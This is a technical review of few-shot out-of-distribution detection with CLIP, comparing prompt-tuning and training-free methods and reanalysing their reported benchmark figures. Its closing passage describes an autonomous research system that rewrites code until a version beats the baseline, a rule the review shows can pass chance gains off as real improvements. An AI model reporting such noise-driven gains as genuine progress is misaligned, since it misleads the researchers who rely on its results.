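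The value of regional training depends heavily on the score. With GL-MCM, it improves on untuned CLIP by only 2.6 points and is four points worse than LoCoOp. With R-MCM and no negative prompts, it improves by 6.8 points. The training loss sums over the 50 best patches, so it makes sense that a score averaging many patches benefits more than one relying on a single patch. IIM also keeps the handwritten prompts for the global feature, whereas LoCoOp's tuned prompts improve both parts of GL-MCM.

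Without S-MCM results for untuned CLIP, we can't tell how much of the last step S-MCM would provide without tuning. The score's settings may also make it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues varied the weight of the new term on a harder test with 500 ImageNet classes, and FPR95 was 34.0% at a weight of 0, 27.8% at 1 and 31.4% at 2. They use 1, which did best on the same OOD collections that they report, and a user with no OOD images could not choose the weight this way.

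That harder test uses the last 500 classes of ImageNet, mostly man-made objects. Untuned MCM has an FPR95 of 49.18% on this half, compared with 14.70% on the first 500 classes, which are mostly animals. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to crowded class prompts, whose average similarity to one another is 0.68 in the harder half and 0.54 in the easier one. The harder half also includes classes such as valley, lakeside and daisy, which resemble the landscapes and plants in the OOD sets, so crowding may not be the only cause.

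With 100 ImageNet classes, untuned CLIP with a regional score can outperform prompts trained on image regions. Zeng and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 23.42% for four-shot Local-Prompt, nine points lower than MCM, the only untuned baseline in that comparison. Chen and colleagues found that untuned GL-MCM reaches 19.21% on the same task, lower than Local-Prompt with four shots or with 16 (19.60% with 16). IIM's 16-shot prompts lower the GL-MCM figure to 13.1%, and S-MCM without negative prompts lowers it to 8.4%.

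## Can a few images help without any stand-in for unfamiliar ones?

GalLoP rejects unfamiliar images about as well as LoCoOp without training on any stand-in for them. FA, Dual-Adapter and SUPREME also train without stand-ins, and *FA* (Lu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for doing so. Lu and colleagues argue that unfamiliar images vary without limit, while backgrounds show only what happens to surround the objects in the training images. They add that a limited number of negative prompts cannot describe everything else either, and that large external collections take a lot of computation to train on. They therefore try to learn more about the ID classes, inspired by earlier work on recognising unknown classes, in which classifiers that did better on their known classes usually also did better at spotting unknown ones.

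Both halves of the argument have weak points. Hendrycks and colleagues found that outliers used in training do not have to resemble the images a detector will meet. Classification accuracy also explains little of the difference in detection. In Lu and colleagues' 16-shot experiments on ImageNet-1K, FA and CoOp had nearly the same accuracy (71.02% and 70.99%), but FA was much better at rejecting unfamiliar images.

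### FA: a tuned prompt that has to beat the handwritten one

FA (Forced prompt leArning) starts with two copies of "a photo of a [class]". It freezes one and tunes the four context vectors of the other, which Lu and colleagues call the forced prompt. Let $s^f_j$ and $s^o_j$ be an image's similarities to the forced and the original prompt for class $j$. The loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s^f_y/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s^f_j/\tau) + \kappa\sum_j \exp(s^o_j/\tau)},$$

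with $\kappa = 3$. At $\kappa = 0$ this is CoOp's loss. The two prompts are identical at the start, so the fraction cannot exceed $1/(1+\kappa)$, or 25%, however well CLIP recognises the image. CoOp's loss is nearly zero on an image that CLIP already classifies confidently, whereas FA's falls only if the forced prompt comes to match the image better than the original does.

Lu and colleagues train at a temperature of 1, where the loss is approximately

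$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA}} \approx \text{constant} - s^f_y + \frac{1}{1+\kappa}\,\bar{s}^f,$$

with $\bar{s}^f$ the average similarity to the forced prompts. Raising all the forced similarities by 0.05 would leave the loss unchanged at $\kappa = 0$ but lower it by about 0.04 at $\kappa = 3$. FA therefore trains the prompts to match ID images better in absolute terms, as well as to tell the classes apart.

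This absolute gain affects the detection score because the frozen prompts stay in the denominator. At temperature 1, the score ranks images by their highest similarity minus a weighted average of their similarities to the prompts, with one quarter of the weight on the forced prompts and three quarters on the frozen ones. If a dog photo has a top similarity of 0.34 and averages of 0.25 for the forced prompts and 0.21 for the frozen ones, the difference is 0.12. For a meadow photo with a top similarity of 0.25 and averages of 0.23 and 0.22, the difference is only 0.03. The dog photo's advantage would disappear if the forced prompts also matched meadows better, and nothing in the loss prevents that.

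Lu and colleagues reran the competing methods themselves, four times each. The table shows FPR95 with 16 images per class, using the GL-MCM score. The last three collections form their harder benchmark, which includes NINCO, a set Bitterwolf and colleagues built to contain no ImageNet objects.

| FPR95 (%) | CoOp | LoCoOp | SCT | FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 15.96 | 18.46 | 15.19 | 14.49 |
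| SUN | 27.26 | 22.43 | 20.00 | 27.65 |
| Places | 35.36 | 31.53 | 29.71 | 31.09 |
| Textures | 48.63 | 43.35 | 44.17 | 29.50 |
| **Standard average** | 31.81 | 28.94 | 27.27 | 25.68 |
| OpenImage-O | 32.23 | 33.87 | 32.24 | 32.10 |
| NINCO | 72.04 | 75.16 | 74.15 | 65.61 |
| ImageNet-O | 67.35 | 68.06 | 68.35 | 63.13 |
| **Harder average** | 57.21 | 59.03 | 58.25 | 53.61 |

FA leads on the standard benchmark only because of Textures. On the other three sets, SCT does better, averaging 21.6% to FA's 24.4%. Lu and colleagues attribute FA's weak result on SUN to the many SUN images that show ImageNet classes. That is plausible, but label errors also cast doubt on the Textures result. About a quarter of Textures images contain ImageNet objects, yet FA with plain MCM accepts only 23.17% of the set.

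The harder benchmark is better evidence for FA, which beats the next best method by 6.4 points on NINCO and 4.2 on ImageNet-O. FA still accepts almost two thirds of the images in each set as familiar.

FA's advantage is largest with one image per class, where its standard average is 27.81%, against 31.62% for SCT and 37.59% for CoOp. Fifteen more images per class improve FA by only two points. Lu and colleagues believe that the forced prompt learns richer class descriptions, but all 1,000 classes share its four vectors, which leaves little room for details about any one class. Giving each class its own vectors raised FPR95 from 25.68% to 29.27%. The images may instead teach the prompt what ImageNet photographs have in common, such as a recognisable object in a setting. That would explain the large gain on Textures, which consists of surface patterns.

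The ablations suggest that the original prompt matters as a reference:

- Replacing its wording with random vectors raised FPR95 to 36.03%.
- Starting the forced prompt from random vectors, with the original prompt intact, raised it only to 26.39%.
- Training with plain cross-entropy, while keeping the frozen prompts in the score, gave 34.29%, so the score alone does not produce the gain.

Lu and colleagues specify the temperature of 1 only for their own loss. If the cross-entropy version used CLIP's usual 0.01, the last comparison changes both the loss and the temperature.

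FA also did well on other ID datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of small satellite images of land use, 16-shot CoOp with MCM had an FPR95 of 95.35% and an AUROC of 48.25%, no better than chance. FA had 39.99% and 90.63%. LoCoOp did better with GL-MCM than with MCM, but still accepted 78.69% of the unfamiliar images. Background patches may be of little help there, because a satellite image of a forest has no object in front of a background.

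FA uses no image or patch as an outlier. In its score, frozen prompts compete with the tuned ones for probability, as negative prompts do in NegPrompt. But the frozen prompts name the ID classes and never change, so they cannot be trained to represent a meadow or a wolf.

### Dual-Adapter: two stores and no training

Dual-Adapter, by Chen, Li and Chen (2024), in *Dual-Adapter*, extends Tip-Adapter's store of labelled images. It sorts the 512 numbers, or channels, of CLIP's features by how well they separate the classes, using

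$$F_i = \lambda S_i + (1-\lambda)V_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the similarity between classes on channel $i$ and $V_i$ is the variance between classes. The 256 channels with the smallest $F_i$ go into a positive store and the rest into a negative one. As printed, the formula favours channels with low variance, the opposite of the stated aim, so the variance term probably needs a minus sign.

Each store works like a Tip-Adapter with its own text. The positive text describes the class, and the negative text uses a template such as "background of [class]". For each test image, the two stores produce class predictions $P_+$ and $P_-$, which share one softmax:

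$$P_{\text{dual}} = \operatorname{softmax}\big([P_+, P_-]/\tau\big).$$

A strong negative prediction therefore lowers the probability of the classes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a jacamar, an ImageNet bird, whose positive prediction should be much higher than its negative one. For a wren, which they treat as unfamiliar, the two should be about equal.

With 16 images per class, the positive store alone had an average FPR95 of 35.58%, the negative store alone 50.11%, and the two together 30.50%. The negative store is a poor detector by itself, but adding it to the positive store helps, most of all on Textures, where FPR95 falls from 51.37% to 38.72%. Chen and colleagues' heat maps show the negative channels responding to backgrounds and secondary objects. The method thus brings back something like a surrogate outlier, since it treats parts of the ID images that do not identify the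 class as evidence against the class. It does not cut out these parts as patches or train on them.

The labelled images seem to contribute little. Dual-Adapter's average FPR95 was 34.38% with one image per class and 34.14% with eight, and on Textures it stayed between 38.7% and 39.3% at every number of shots. Chen and colleagues searched over the weight given to the stored images and allowed it to be zero, so the search could have produced this pattern by choosing weights near zero. The gain over untuned MCM would then come mainly from the choice of channels and from the text, which includes more detailed class descriptions than "a photo of a [class]".

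The results also depend on information that a user would not have. Chen and colleagues choose the negative template according to the OOD dataset and search for the best temperature and weights during inference. They report a 3.5-point lead over 16-shot LoCoOp, but they score LoCoOp with MCM. With GL-MCM, LoCoOp's published FPR95 is 28.66%, which is better than Dual-Adapter's. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, Dual-Adapter improved the average over MCM by seven points but raised FPR95 on iNaturalist from 31.98% to 40.89%.

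A method can store images without a negative side. *GP-Adapter* fits a separate Gaussian process to each class, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a variance, which measures its uncertainty. The variance is small near the class's stored images and grows with distance. An ID image is close to one class and far from most others, so its variances range widely, while an unfamiliar image is far from all of them. The score multiplies the largest class probability by

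$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\max} - \sigma^2_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\max} + \sigma^2_{\min}},$$

where the two variances are the largest and smallest over the classes. Variances between 0.2 and 0.9 give a factor of 1.64, and variances between 0.8 and 0.9 give 1.06. The few images here mark where the known classes lie, and distance from them takes the place of an example to reject.

### SUPREME: comparing images with images

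CLIP places images and texts in separate parts of its feature space. Because of this separation, called the modality gap, an image is often farther from its correct caption than from an unrelated image. In *Mitigating the Modality Gap*, Wang, Riddell and colleagues measured a distance of 0.87 between the average ImageNet image and the average class text, with every feature scaled to length 1. They argue that an unfamiliar image may lie close to a class text because of its position in the space rather than what it shows.

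Their remedy is to add an image prototype for every class, the average feature of its labelled images. Before any tuning, they computed MCM once with the text prompts and once with the image prototypes, then averaged the two scores. The test used 100 ImageNet classes and all their training images, so it was not a few-shot test:

| FPR95 (%) | Text prompts | Image prototypes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
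| iNaturalist | 18.13 | 26.06 | 14.76 |
| SUN | 36.45 | 39.25 | 30.28 |
| Places | 34.52 | 40.59 | 34.04 |
| Textures | 41.22 | 18.46 | 17.66 |
| Average | 32.58 | 31.09 | 24.18 |

Image prototypes alone do worse than text on three of the four sets, which suggests that the modality gap is not the main problem. Averaging the two works better mainly because they make different mistakes. Image prototypes are good at rejecting textures, which look unlike any ImageNet photograph, while text is better at rejecting plants and scenes.

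Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that image prototypes widen the average gap between ID and OOD scores. They assume that an OOD image matches all classes equally well, which excludes cases such as a wolf shown to a classifier of dog breeds. They also assume that an ID image lies closer to its own class's image prototype than to its own class's text, and conclude that using image prototypes must raise its score. This does not follow, because softmax depends on the difference between the similarity to the right class and the similarities to the others, and an image may lie closer to every image prototype than to the corresponding text. For example, an image with similarities of 0.25 to its own class's text and 0.15 to the other texts has a difference of 0.10. If its similarities are 0.80 to its own class's image prototype and 0.72 to the others, the difference falls to 0.08.

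SUPREME, the tuned version, adds a random vector $b$ to CoCoOp's image-dependent shift $h(x)$ of the context vectors. It draws $b$ from a Gaussian distribution that it fits to the training images:

$$t_m = [v_1 + h(x) + b,\ \dots,\ v_{16} + h(x) + b,\ c_m].$$

The random shift is meant to keep the prompts from overfitting the few images, and its mean replaces it at test time. SUPREME also learns two linear maps, one from image features to the text region and one back. One loss trains a mapped feature to match its class, and another trains the round trip to return the original feature. The detection score averages four MCM scores, which compare the original and mapped image features with both the text prompts and the image prototypes.

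With 16 images per class, SUPREME had an average FPR95 of 20.70% and an AUROC of 95.38% on the standard benchmark, and 71.8% ID accuracy. Scoring the same model with plain MCM raised FPR95 to 26.02%. Removing the image-dependent prompts raised it to 28.12%, and removing the linear maps raised it to 28.74%. Computing the prototypes from all the training images, instead of the same 16 per class, lowered FPR95 only from 20.70% to 20.28%. Wang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 28.73% with one image per class, but that figure also uses prototypes from the full training set, so it does not show how SUPREME performs when a user has only one labelled image per class.

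Wang and colleagues say SUPREME adds no inference overhead compared with MCM. But its prompts change with every image, as CoCoOp's do, so it is likely to be slow at test time too.

On near-OOD images from the OpenOOD benchmark, SUPREME had an FPR95 of 71.44%, compared with 85.37% for MCM and 87.95% for LoCoOp. The baselines need checking, because Wang and colleagues also list an FPR95 of 69.87% for MCM on OpenOOD's far-OOD images. Those images usually come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. On the standard benchmark, MCM's FPR95 is about 31% for iNaturalist and 58% for Textures, so an average of 69.87% across the three sets would require an FPR95 above 100% on OpenImage-O.

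SUPREME uses no outliers or stand-ins for them. Wang and colleagues tested whether outlier names would help by adding a score from EOE, which uses a language model to propose names of unfamiliar classes. FPR95 improved from 20.70% to 19.63%, but AUROC worsened from 95.38% to 94.93%. Outlier names therefore added little to the finished detector, though this test does not show whether outliers would have helped during training.

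### The reply from supporters of surrogate outliers

Lu and colleagues' own tables contain the best evidence that background patches help. The comparison between LoCoOp and CoOp comes close to isolating their effect. On the standard benchmark, LoCoOp had a lower FPR95 than CoOp at every number of shots: 32.53% against 37.59% with one image per class, 29.99% against 34.35% with four, and 28.94% against 31.81% with 16. FA differs from CoOp in its loss, its score and possibly its training temperature, so its success does not show that outliers are useless. Adding a background loss to FA might also improve its results on SUN and Places, where it does worse than SCT.

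The harder benchmark weakens this reply. LoCoOp does no better than CoOp there at any number of shots, with 62.56% against 61.01% at one shot and 59.03% against 57.21% at 16. A supporter could still argue that the patches are the wrong outliers for these sets, because training on scenery does little to help a model detect unfamiliar objects. Recent work is still looking for better outliers. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* refines how the patches are selected, while *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) retrieves real outlier images from Wikimedia Commons to suit the user's list of classes.

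None of the three papers trains its method with and without a background loss. A controlled test would take one tunable prompt and train it in four ways, with cross-entropy or FA's loss, each with and without LoCoOp's extra term. The four versions would need to share:

- the image encoder, since *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), which covers CLIP and two other models, reports that rankings of zero-shot detectors do not transfer;
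- the labelled images, over several random draws;
- the number of context vectors, their starting words, the training temperature and the number of epochs;
- the detection score and any extra class descriptions, with every setting fixed before anyone looks at OOD images.

The test sets matter as much. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) uses three levels of difficulty: the four standard collections, then OpenImage-O, NINCO and ImageNet-O, then small groups of ImageNet classes tested against one another. Reporting results separately for each set would keep Textures from determining the overall result. If the background loss lowered FPR95 under cross-entropy but not under FA's loss, the forced prompt would be a substitute for outliers. If it helped under both, the prompt would be learning different things from the background loss and FA's loss.

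## How large are the gains when runs are repeated and compared fairly?

On the standard benchmark, untuned CLIP has an average FPR95 of 42.82%, and LoCoOp, tuned on 16 images per class, has 28.66%. The figure for untuned CLIP uses the MCM score and LoCoOp's uses GL-MCM, so tuning explains only part of the difference. The intermediate results of Miyai and colleagues separate the contributions:

| | FPR95 (%) | Change | AUROC (%) | Change |
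|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP, MCM | 42.82 | | 90.76 | |
| Untuned CLIP, GL-MCM | 35.47 | −7.35 | 90.83 | +0.07 |
| CoOp, 16 shots, GL-MCM | 30.67 | −4.80 | 91.82 | +0.99 |
| LoCoOp, 16 shots, GL-MCM | 28.66 | −2.01 | 93.52 | +1.70 |

Changing the score gives about half of the FPR95 gain and requires no training. Ordinary prompt tuning (CoOp) gives about a third, and LoCoOp's background loss gives about a seventh. The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If the score is changed last, that change lowers FPR95 by 5.3 points, CoOp by 6.0 and the background loss by 2.9.

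The results differ on AUROC. When components are added in the table's order, the background loss contributes most, about two points each on SUN, Places and Textures, while the change of score adds almost nothing. With MCM used throughout, the background loss adds only 0.76 points. It helps on both measures, but by much less than the headline drop of 14 points.

### Repeated runs

Miyai and colleagues did not report how much their runs varied, but *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* does. It compares its own method, Mambo, which learns a prompt for the background, with repeated runs of four others, including SCT, which weights LoCoOp's losses by the model's confidence, and Local-Prompt, which trains prompts on image regions. Standard deviations are in brackets, and CoOp uses GL-MCM.

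| Average FPR95 (%) | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 37.12 (2.75) | 34.68 (2.34) | 32.76 (0.22) | 31.91 (1.06) |
| LoCoOp | 32.27 (2.50) | 31.99 (0.73) | 29.41 (1.56) | 29.01 (1.48) |
| SCT | 33.56 (4.25) | 30.82 (1.80) | 28.14 (0.42) | 27.78 (1.56) |
| Local-Prompt | 34.05 (2.75) | 30.79 (2.48) | 27.45 (0.53) | 24.88 (0.24) |
| Mambo | 30.38 (0.48) | 27.50 (0.87) | 26.65 (0.07) | 25.31 (0.30) |

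The paper mentions "several repeats" without giving a number. If there were three, as in the LoCoOp paper, the standard error of the difference between two methods with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{3}}.$$

With so few runs, a difference should be about three times its standard error to rule out chance with any confidence. At 16 shots, SCT leads LoCoOp by 1.23 points with a standard error of 1.24, so the two are indistinguishable. Local-Prompt and Mambo are clearly ahead of LoCoOp, by 4.1 and 3.7 points, and probably ahead of SCT. Local-Prompt leads Mambo by 0.43 points, about twice the standard error, which is too little to rank them.

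LoCoOp leads CoOp by 2.9 points at 16 shots, or 2.8 standard errors. That would be borderline on its own, but LoCoOp leads at all four numbers of shots, and Lu and colleagues found the same in their own runs, so the advantage of the background loss over plain tuning looks reliable. SCT's advantage over LoCoOp looks unreliable. Yu and colleagues reported leads of 3.9 points at one shot and 3.0 at 16, but in these runs SCT is worse than LoCoOp at one shot and has a lower average AUROC at 16 shots (92.82% against 93.26%).

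At one shot, few rankings among the four specialised methods are reliable. SCT's FPR95 on iNaturalist averages 21.37% with a standard deviation of 11.25 points, so one draw of training images could give about 10% and another more than 30%. Only Mambo is clearly better than untuned GL-MCM, which needs no training images and has an FPR95 of 35.47%. Mambo has a low average and also varies little between runs.

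The standard deviations are themselves rough estimates. At four shots, the standard deviation of Mambo's average FPR95 is only 0.07 points, although it is 2.41 points on iNaturalist and 3.16 on Textures. The errors on different datasets happened to cancel out, and the average would probably vary more in another set of runs.

According to the paper's text, Mambo ranks first at every number of shots. In its table, however, Local-Prompt does better at 16 shots, with a lower FPR95 and a higher AUROC (94.40% against 93.68%). Local-Prompt's average AUROC is higher at every number of shots, though by only 0.02 points at two shots.

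Local-Prompt also does better in the repeated runs than the 28.27% in its own paper. The improvement is mainly on Textures. Zeng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added LoCoOp's global prompts and reached 24.52%, so the repeated runs may have used that combined version.

### Numbers copied between papers

Most comparison tables mix new runs with numbers from earlier papers, which is risky because a method's results can change when someone reruns it. NPOS, the detector trained on all of ImageNet, has a published average FPR95 of 37.93%, but Miyai and colleagues got 42.20% when they ran it with the same scoring function. This 4.3-point difference is twice LoCoOp's gain over CoOp when both use GL-MCM.

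The LoCoOp paper reports an FPR95 of 47.75% for ODIN, an older detector. The Mambo paper reports 90.23% and marks that row as taken from earlier few-shot papers. It also states that Mambo's one-shot FPR95 is 71.95% lower than ODIN's, but that percentage comes from Mambo's 16-shot result. The one-shot result is 66% lower, and either comparison means little if the 90.23% figure is wrong.

Copied results can also be reported under the wrong experimental setting. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents GOOD, a method that keeps the tuned model close to untuned CLIP. In its 16-shot comparison, all eight of CoOp's results on the four collections are identical to the four-shot results in the LoCoOp paper. The comparison lists CoOp's average FPR95 as 41.49%, but its published 16-shot average is 36.83%.

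Even the four-shot results average 40.39%, not 41.49%, which is the mean without SUN. The same omission explains the averages that Li and colleagues list for untuned MCM (44.46% instead of 42.76%), one-shot CoOp (46.90% instead of 44.81%) and NPOS (35.99% instead of 37.93%). These rows probably came from the ID-like paper, where Bai and colleagues left SUN out of their averages and tested one and four images per class. The averages for GOOD itself include SUN, so the table makes CoOp look worse than it is and NPOS look better.

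Li and colleagues' own runs are more useful, because they cover two methods whose original results were hard to compare. With 16 images per class, NegPrompt, which learns two shared negative templates, had an average FPR95 of 37.34%. ID-like, which trains on random crops, had 31.91%, and LoCoOp had 29.39%. With one image per class, NegPrompt had 62.08%. NegPrompt's original paper reported 23.01% with 16 images, well ahead of LoCoOp. Li and colleagues may have trained NegPrompt badly, but its FPR95 was 14 points higher in their runs, so it needs a further independent test before it can be ranked above LoCoOp.

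A similar problem affects results on OpenOOD, another benchmark. The Mambo paper reports that Mambo's average FPR95 over iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O is 56.53%. Given its results on iNaturalist and Textures in the main experiments, its FPR95 on OpenImage-O would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible. Wang and colleagues' figure for MCM on this benchmark had the same problem, so the cause may lie in how the OpenOOD tests are run. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these figures should not be compared with those from the standard benchmark.

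### A strong result with unclear baselines

*Beyond Raw Similarity* reports a lower FPR95 than any few-shot method in the repeated runs, 18.53%, with a standard deviation of 4.00 over three seeds. Its method, MM-Log, keeps the untuned image and text features $z_0$ and $t_0$ and adds tuned versions $z_a$ and $t_a$. The similarity to class $c$ is

$$S_c = (z_0 + z_a)\cdot(t_{0,c} + t_{a,c}) = z_0 \cdot t_{0,c} + z_0 \cdot t_{a,c} + z_a \cdot t_{0,c} + z_a \cdot t_{a,c}.$$

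The detection score is the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of $\exp(S_c)$ over all classes. An unfamiliar image must match both the tuned and untuned features to score high.

The mixed terms matter most in the ablation. The untuned term alone has an FPR95 of 42.63%, the fully tuned term alone 45.88%, and their sum 46.61%. Adding the similarity between untuned image features and tuned prompts to the fully tuned term lowers FPR95 to 21.37%. Going from three terms to all four lowers it from 19.86% to 18.53%, which is well within the variation between runs.

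The paper also proves an upper bound, $S_c \le 4\cos(\delta/2)$, where $\delta$ is the larger of the angles by which tuning moved the image and text features. The bound is meant to show that images with a large $\delta$ get low scores. It guarantees a separation from familiar images only if $\delta$ is more than twice the largest angle between the image and text features of any familiar image. In untuned CLIP that angle is at least about 73 degrees, so $\delta$ would have to exceed 146 degrees, and the support for MM-Log is therefore experimental.

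The baselines in that experiment are unusually weak. LoCoOp has an FPR95 of 38.85%, ten points worse than in other groups' 16-shot runs, and SCT has 39.46%. LoCoOp's figure is close to the 40.17% that Miyai and colleagues got with one image per class and plain MCM, and the CoOp row also resembles their one-shot MCM result. The results table omits the number of images per class. If the baselines are one-shot, switching them to GL-MCM would cut MM-Log's lead over LoCoOp by about six points, and if MM-Log used more images than the baselines, the comparison is unfair. The table also prints ± 0.00 beside the numbers copied from other papers, which implies that they don't vary between runs, though nobody measured this.

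### Detectors that need no labelled images

Labelled images have a cost, so few-shot tuning should also do better than detectors that use none. GL-MCM is the simplest of these. It is a post-hoc score, meaning that it only changes how the user reads the output of a frozen model. NegLabel, which adds words unrelated to the classes, is another. It uses 10,000 such words, and its score is the share of the softmax that goes to the real classes:

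$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{m} \exp(s_m/\tau)}{\sum_{m}\exp(s_m/\tau) + \sum_{l=1}^{10{,}000}\exp(n_l/\tau)},$$

where $s_m$ is the image's similarity to class $m$, $n_l$ its similarity to word $l$ and $\tau = 0.01$. Its average FPR95 of 25.40% is lower than 16-shot LoCoOp's. CSP, which also collects candidate words, reaches 17.51%.

Two methods from 2026 go further by learning from the unlabelled images that arrive during testing. Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *TTL*, start with one extra prompt per class, worded like the ordinary class prompt. For every batch of 64 test images, their method, Test-time Textual Learning (TTL), does the following:

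1. It computes MCM scores and divides the images into probably familiar and probably unfamiliar, at the threshold that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible.
2. It tunes the words before the class name in the extra prompts, so that they match the probably unfamiliar images and not the familiar ones.
3. It divides the unfamiliar group again and moves the prompts away from the doubtful half, which may contain familiar images.
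4. It stores up to 2,048 of the resulting text vectors, keeping those least similar to the ID classes.

An image's final score is its MCM score minus a small multiple of its highest similarity to a stored vector. The loss in step 2 alone lowers the FPR95 from 42.77% to 30.56%. Adding the stored vectors lowers it to 18.40%, and also adding step 3 lowers it to 12.46%. TTL takes 11.40 milliseconds per image, compared with 8.18 for MCM. If TTL stops learning after 1,280 images, the FPR95 is 14.21% and the time falls to 8.36 milliseconds.

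*Respecting Modality Gap* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adjusts text vectors directly instead of prompts. The method starts with the vectors for the class names and NegLabel's 10,000 words. A test image with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 moves the class vectors towards image features that CLIP assigns to them, and an image scoring at most 0.05 does the same for the word vectors. Images with scores in between leave the vectors unchanged. The average FPR95 over ten runs was 12.79%, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

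Hu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about the gap between text vectors and the best class vectors that one could learn from images. They prove that the total squared distance is at least

$$\sum_{y} 2\,\big(1 - \lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{S}}(r_y)\rVert\big),$$

where $r_y$ is the text vector of class $y$ and $\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{S}}$ projects it onto the space $\mathcal{S}$ spanned by the image features. They conclude that better prompts cannot close the gap. But CLIP's features have only 512 numbers. Once the images include 512 linearly independent features, $\mathcal{S}$ is the whole space, the projection leaves $r_y$ unchanged, and the bound is zero. A benchmark with tens of thousands of images almost certainly meets that condition. The gap exists, as Wang and colleagues measured, but this theorem does not show that it is unavoidable.

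| Detector | Uses | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GL-MCM | class names | 35.47 | 90.83 |
| NegLabel | unrelated words | 25.40 | 94.21 |
| CSP | unrelated words | 17.51 | 95.76 |
| Hu and colleagues | unrelated words, test images | 12.79 | 97.75 |
| TTL | test images | 12.46 | 97.29 |
| LoCoOp, 16 shots | labelled images | 28.66 | 93.52 |
| Local-Prompt, 16 shots, repeated runs | labelled images | 24.88 | 94.40 |

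On these figures, few-shot tuning no longer has a clear advantage over detectors that need no labelled images. However, the methods that learn during testing see real unfamiliar images before they score later ones, which the few-shot setting forbids. The benchmark also suits them, because its stream combines ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 10,000 photographs of plants, so one image in six is unfamiliar and all the unfamiliar ones are alike. If the stream is evenly mixed, the 1,280 images that TTL needs include about 210 plants. In practice, unfamiliar images may be rare, and each may be of a different kind.

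Combining labelled images with test images can also help. Ye and colleagues replaced MCM, TTL's starting score, with FA, which tunes a prompt on labelled images. The average FPR95 fell to 5.88%, compared with 25.75% for FA alone. Prompts from LAPT, which tunes on automatically collected images, similarly lowered the average FPR95 of Hu and colleagues' method from 12.79% to 10.16%.

FPR95s this low are a concern because the benchmark labels some images that contain ImageNet objects as out-of-distribution. A detector that correctly accepted all such images would have an average FPR95 of about 22% by Bitterwolf and colleagues' counts, even if SUN had none, and 31% with Bai and colleagues' count for SUN included. The two groups may have counted differently, so neither figure is exact, but any method well below 20% must be rejecting many images that contain an ImageNet object. Learning during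 testing may encourage this, because a detector can learn what photographs from Places look like and reject them whatever they show.

iNaturalist is the safest place to compare methods, since its labels are mostly right. NegLabel has an FPR95 of 1.91% there, compared with 9.01% for 16-shot Local-Prompt and 17.27% for LoCoOp in the repeated runs. For rejecting plants at least, words are a better source of information than background patches.

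### Choosing settings and a threshold

A few-shot user has no OOD images, so they can't directly test which settings reject them best. Researchers have the test collections, and most use them to show how performance changes with each setting. Miyai and colleagues did this for LoCoOp's rank cut-off $K$ and loss weight $\lambda$. Their chosen values probably benefit little from this access to test data, because many other values work nearly as well. At $K = 980$, only about one patch per image counts as background, and LoCoOp still does much better than CoOp. LoCoOp also beats CoOp at every $\lambda$ below 1 that they tried.

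Mambo is more sensitive to its hyperparameters. Its paper varies $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.4 and the threshold setting $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2.5, and describes performance outside these ranges as "very bad". A user who starts with a poor value would get no warning, because accuracy on the ID classes does not reliably reflect how well the model rejects OOD inputs.

A user can sometimes estimate a suitable setting mathematically. Differences between MCM scores are inversely proportional to the number of classes, so a suitable weight for TTL's stored vectors should be too. TTL uses a weight of 0.0005 on ImageNet-1K and 0.006 on CIFAR-100. Multiplied by the number of classes, these are 0.5 and 0.6, so a user could start from about 0.5 divided by the number of classes. A user could also tune on some of the ID classes and treat the others as unfamiliar. This needs no outside images, but it would favour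 settings that work on unfamiliar images close to the task.

Researchers set the threshold on the full ID test set, which for ImageNet-1K is all 50,000 validation images. A few-shot user has no such set, and the training images are a poor substitute because tuning has raised their scores. A threshold based on them would probably reject more than 5% of new ID images.

Holding back some labelled images avoids that bias but gives a noisy threshold. With 100 held-back images, the share of new ID images that pass has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Suppose that ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that the detector has LoCoOp's AUROC of 93.5%. When 95% of ID images pass, the FPR, which is the share of OOD images that pass, is 31%. The FPR rises to 40% if 97% of ID images pass and falls to 25% if 93% pass. An ordinary error in the threshold can therefore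 change the FPR by more than the gap between LoCoOp and the best few-shot method in the repeated runs.

### An autonomous system tries to improve LoCoOp

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues gave the paper and code for LoCoOp, a project Atsuyuki Miyai had also led, to a system that does research without human help. A language model lists the paper's weaknesses and proposes ideas, and Claude Code, a coding agent, implements them. The system then changes the code up to 50 times, stopping as soon as a version beats the baseline. It then runs ablations and writes a paper. The study also used GL-MCM and a method for detecting a language model's training data as starting points.

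Miyai and colleagues evaluated about ten ideas for each starting paper. People filtered out some, others failed to beat the baseline, and one succeeded. The improvement was small for LoCoOp. The team submitted papers from an earlier version of its system to Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI systems. The conference rejected them, and its AI reviewers criticised the limited improvement and the lack of comparisons with other methods. The team accepts both criticisms.

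The stopping rule makes small improvements hard to interpret. A change with no real effect still beats the previous run about half the time, so if five such changes are tried, the chance that at least one appears to succeed is about 97%. LoCoOp's FPR95 varies by about 1.5 points between 16-shot runs, enough to produce a modest gain by luck. The team acknowledges that some of the successes may be due to chance and may not carry over to other datasets.

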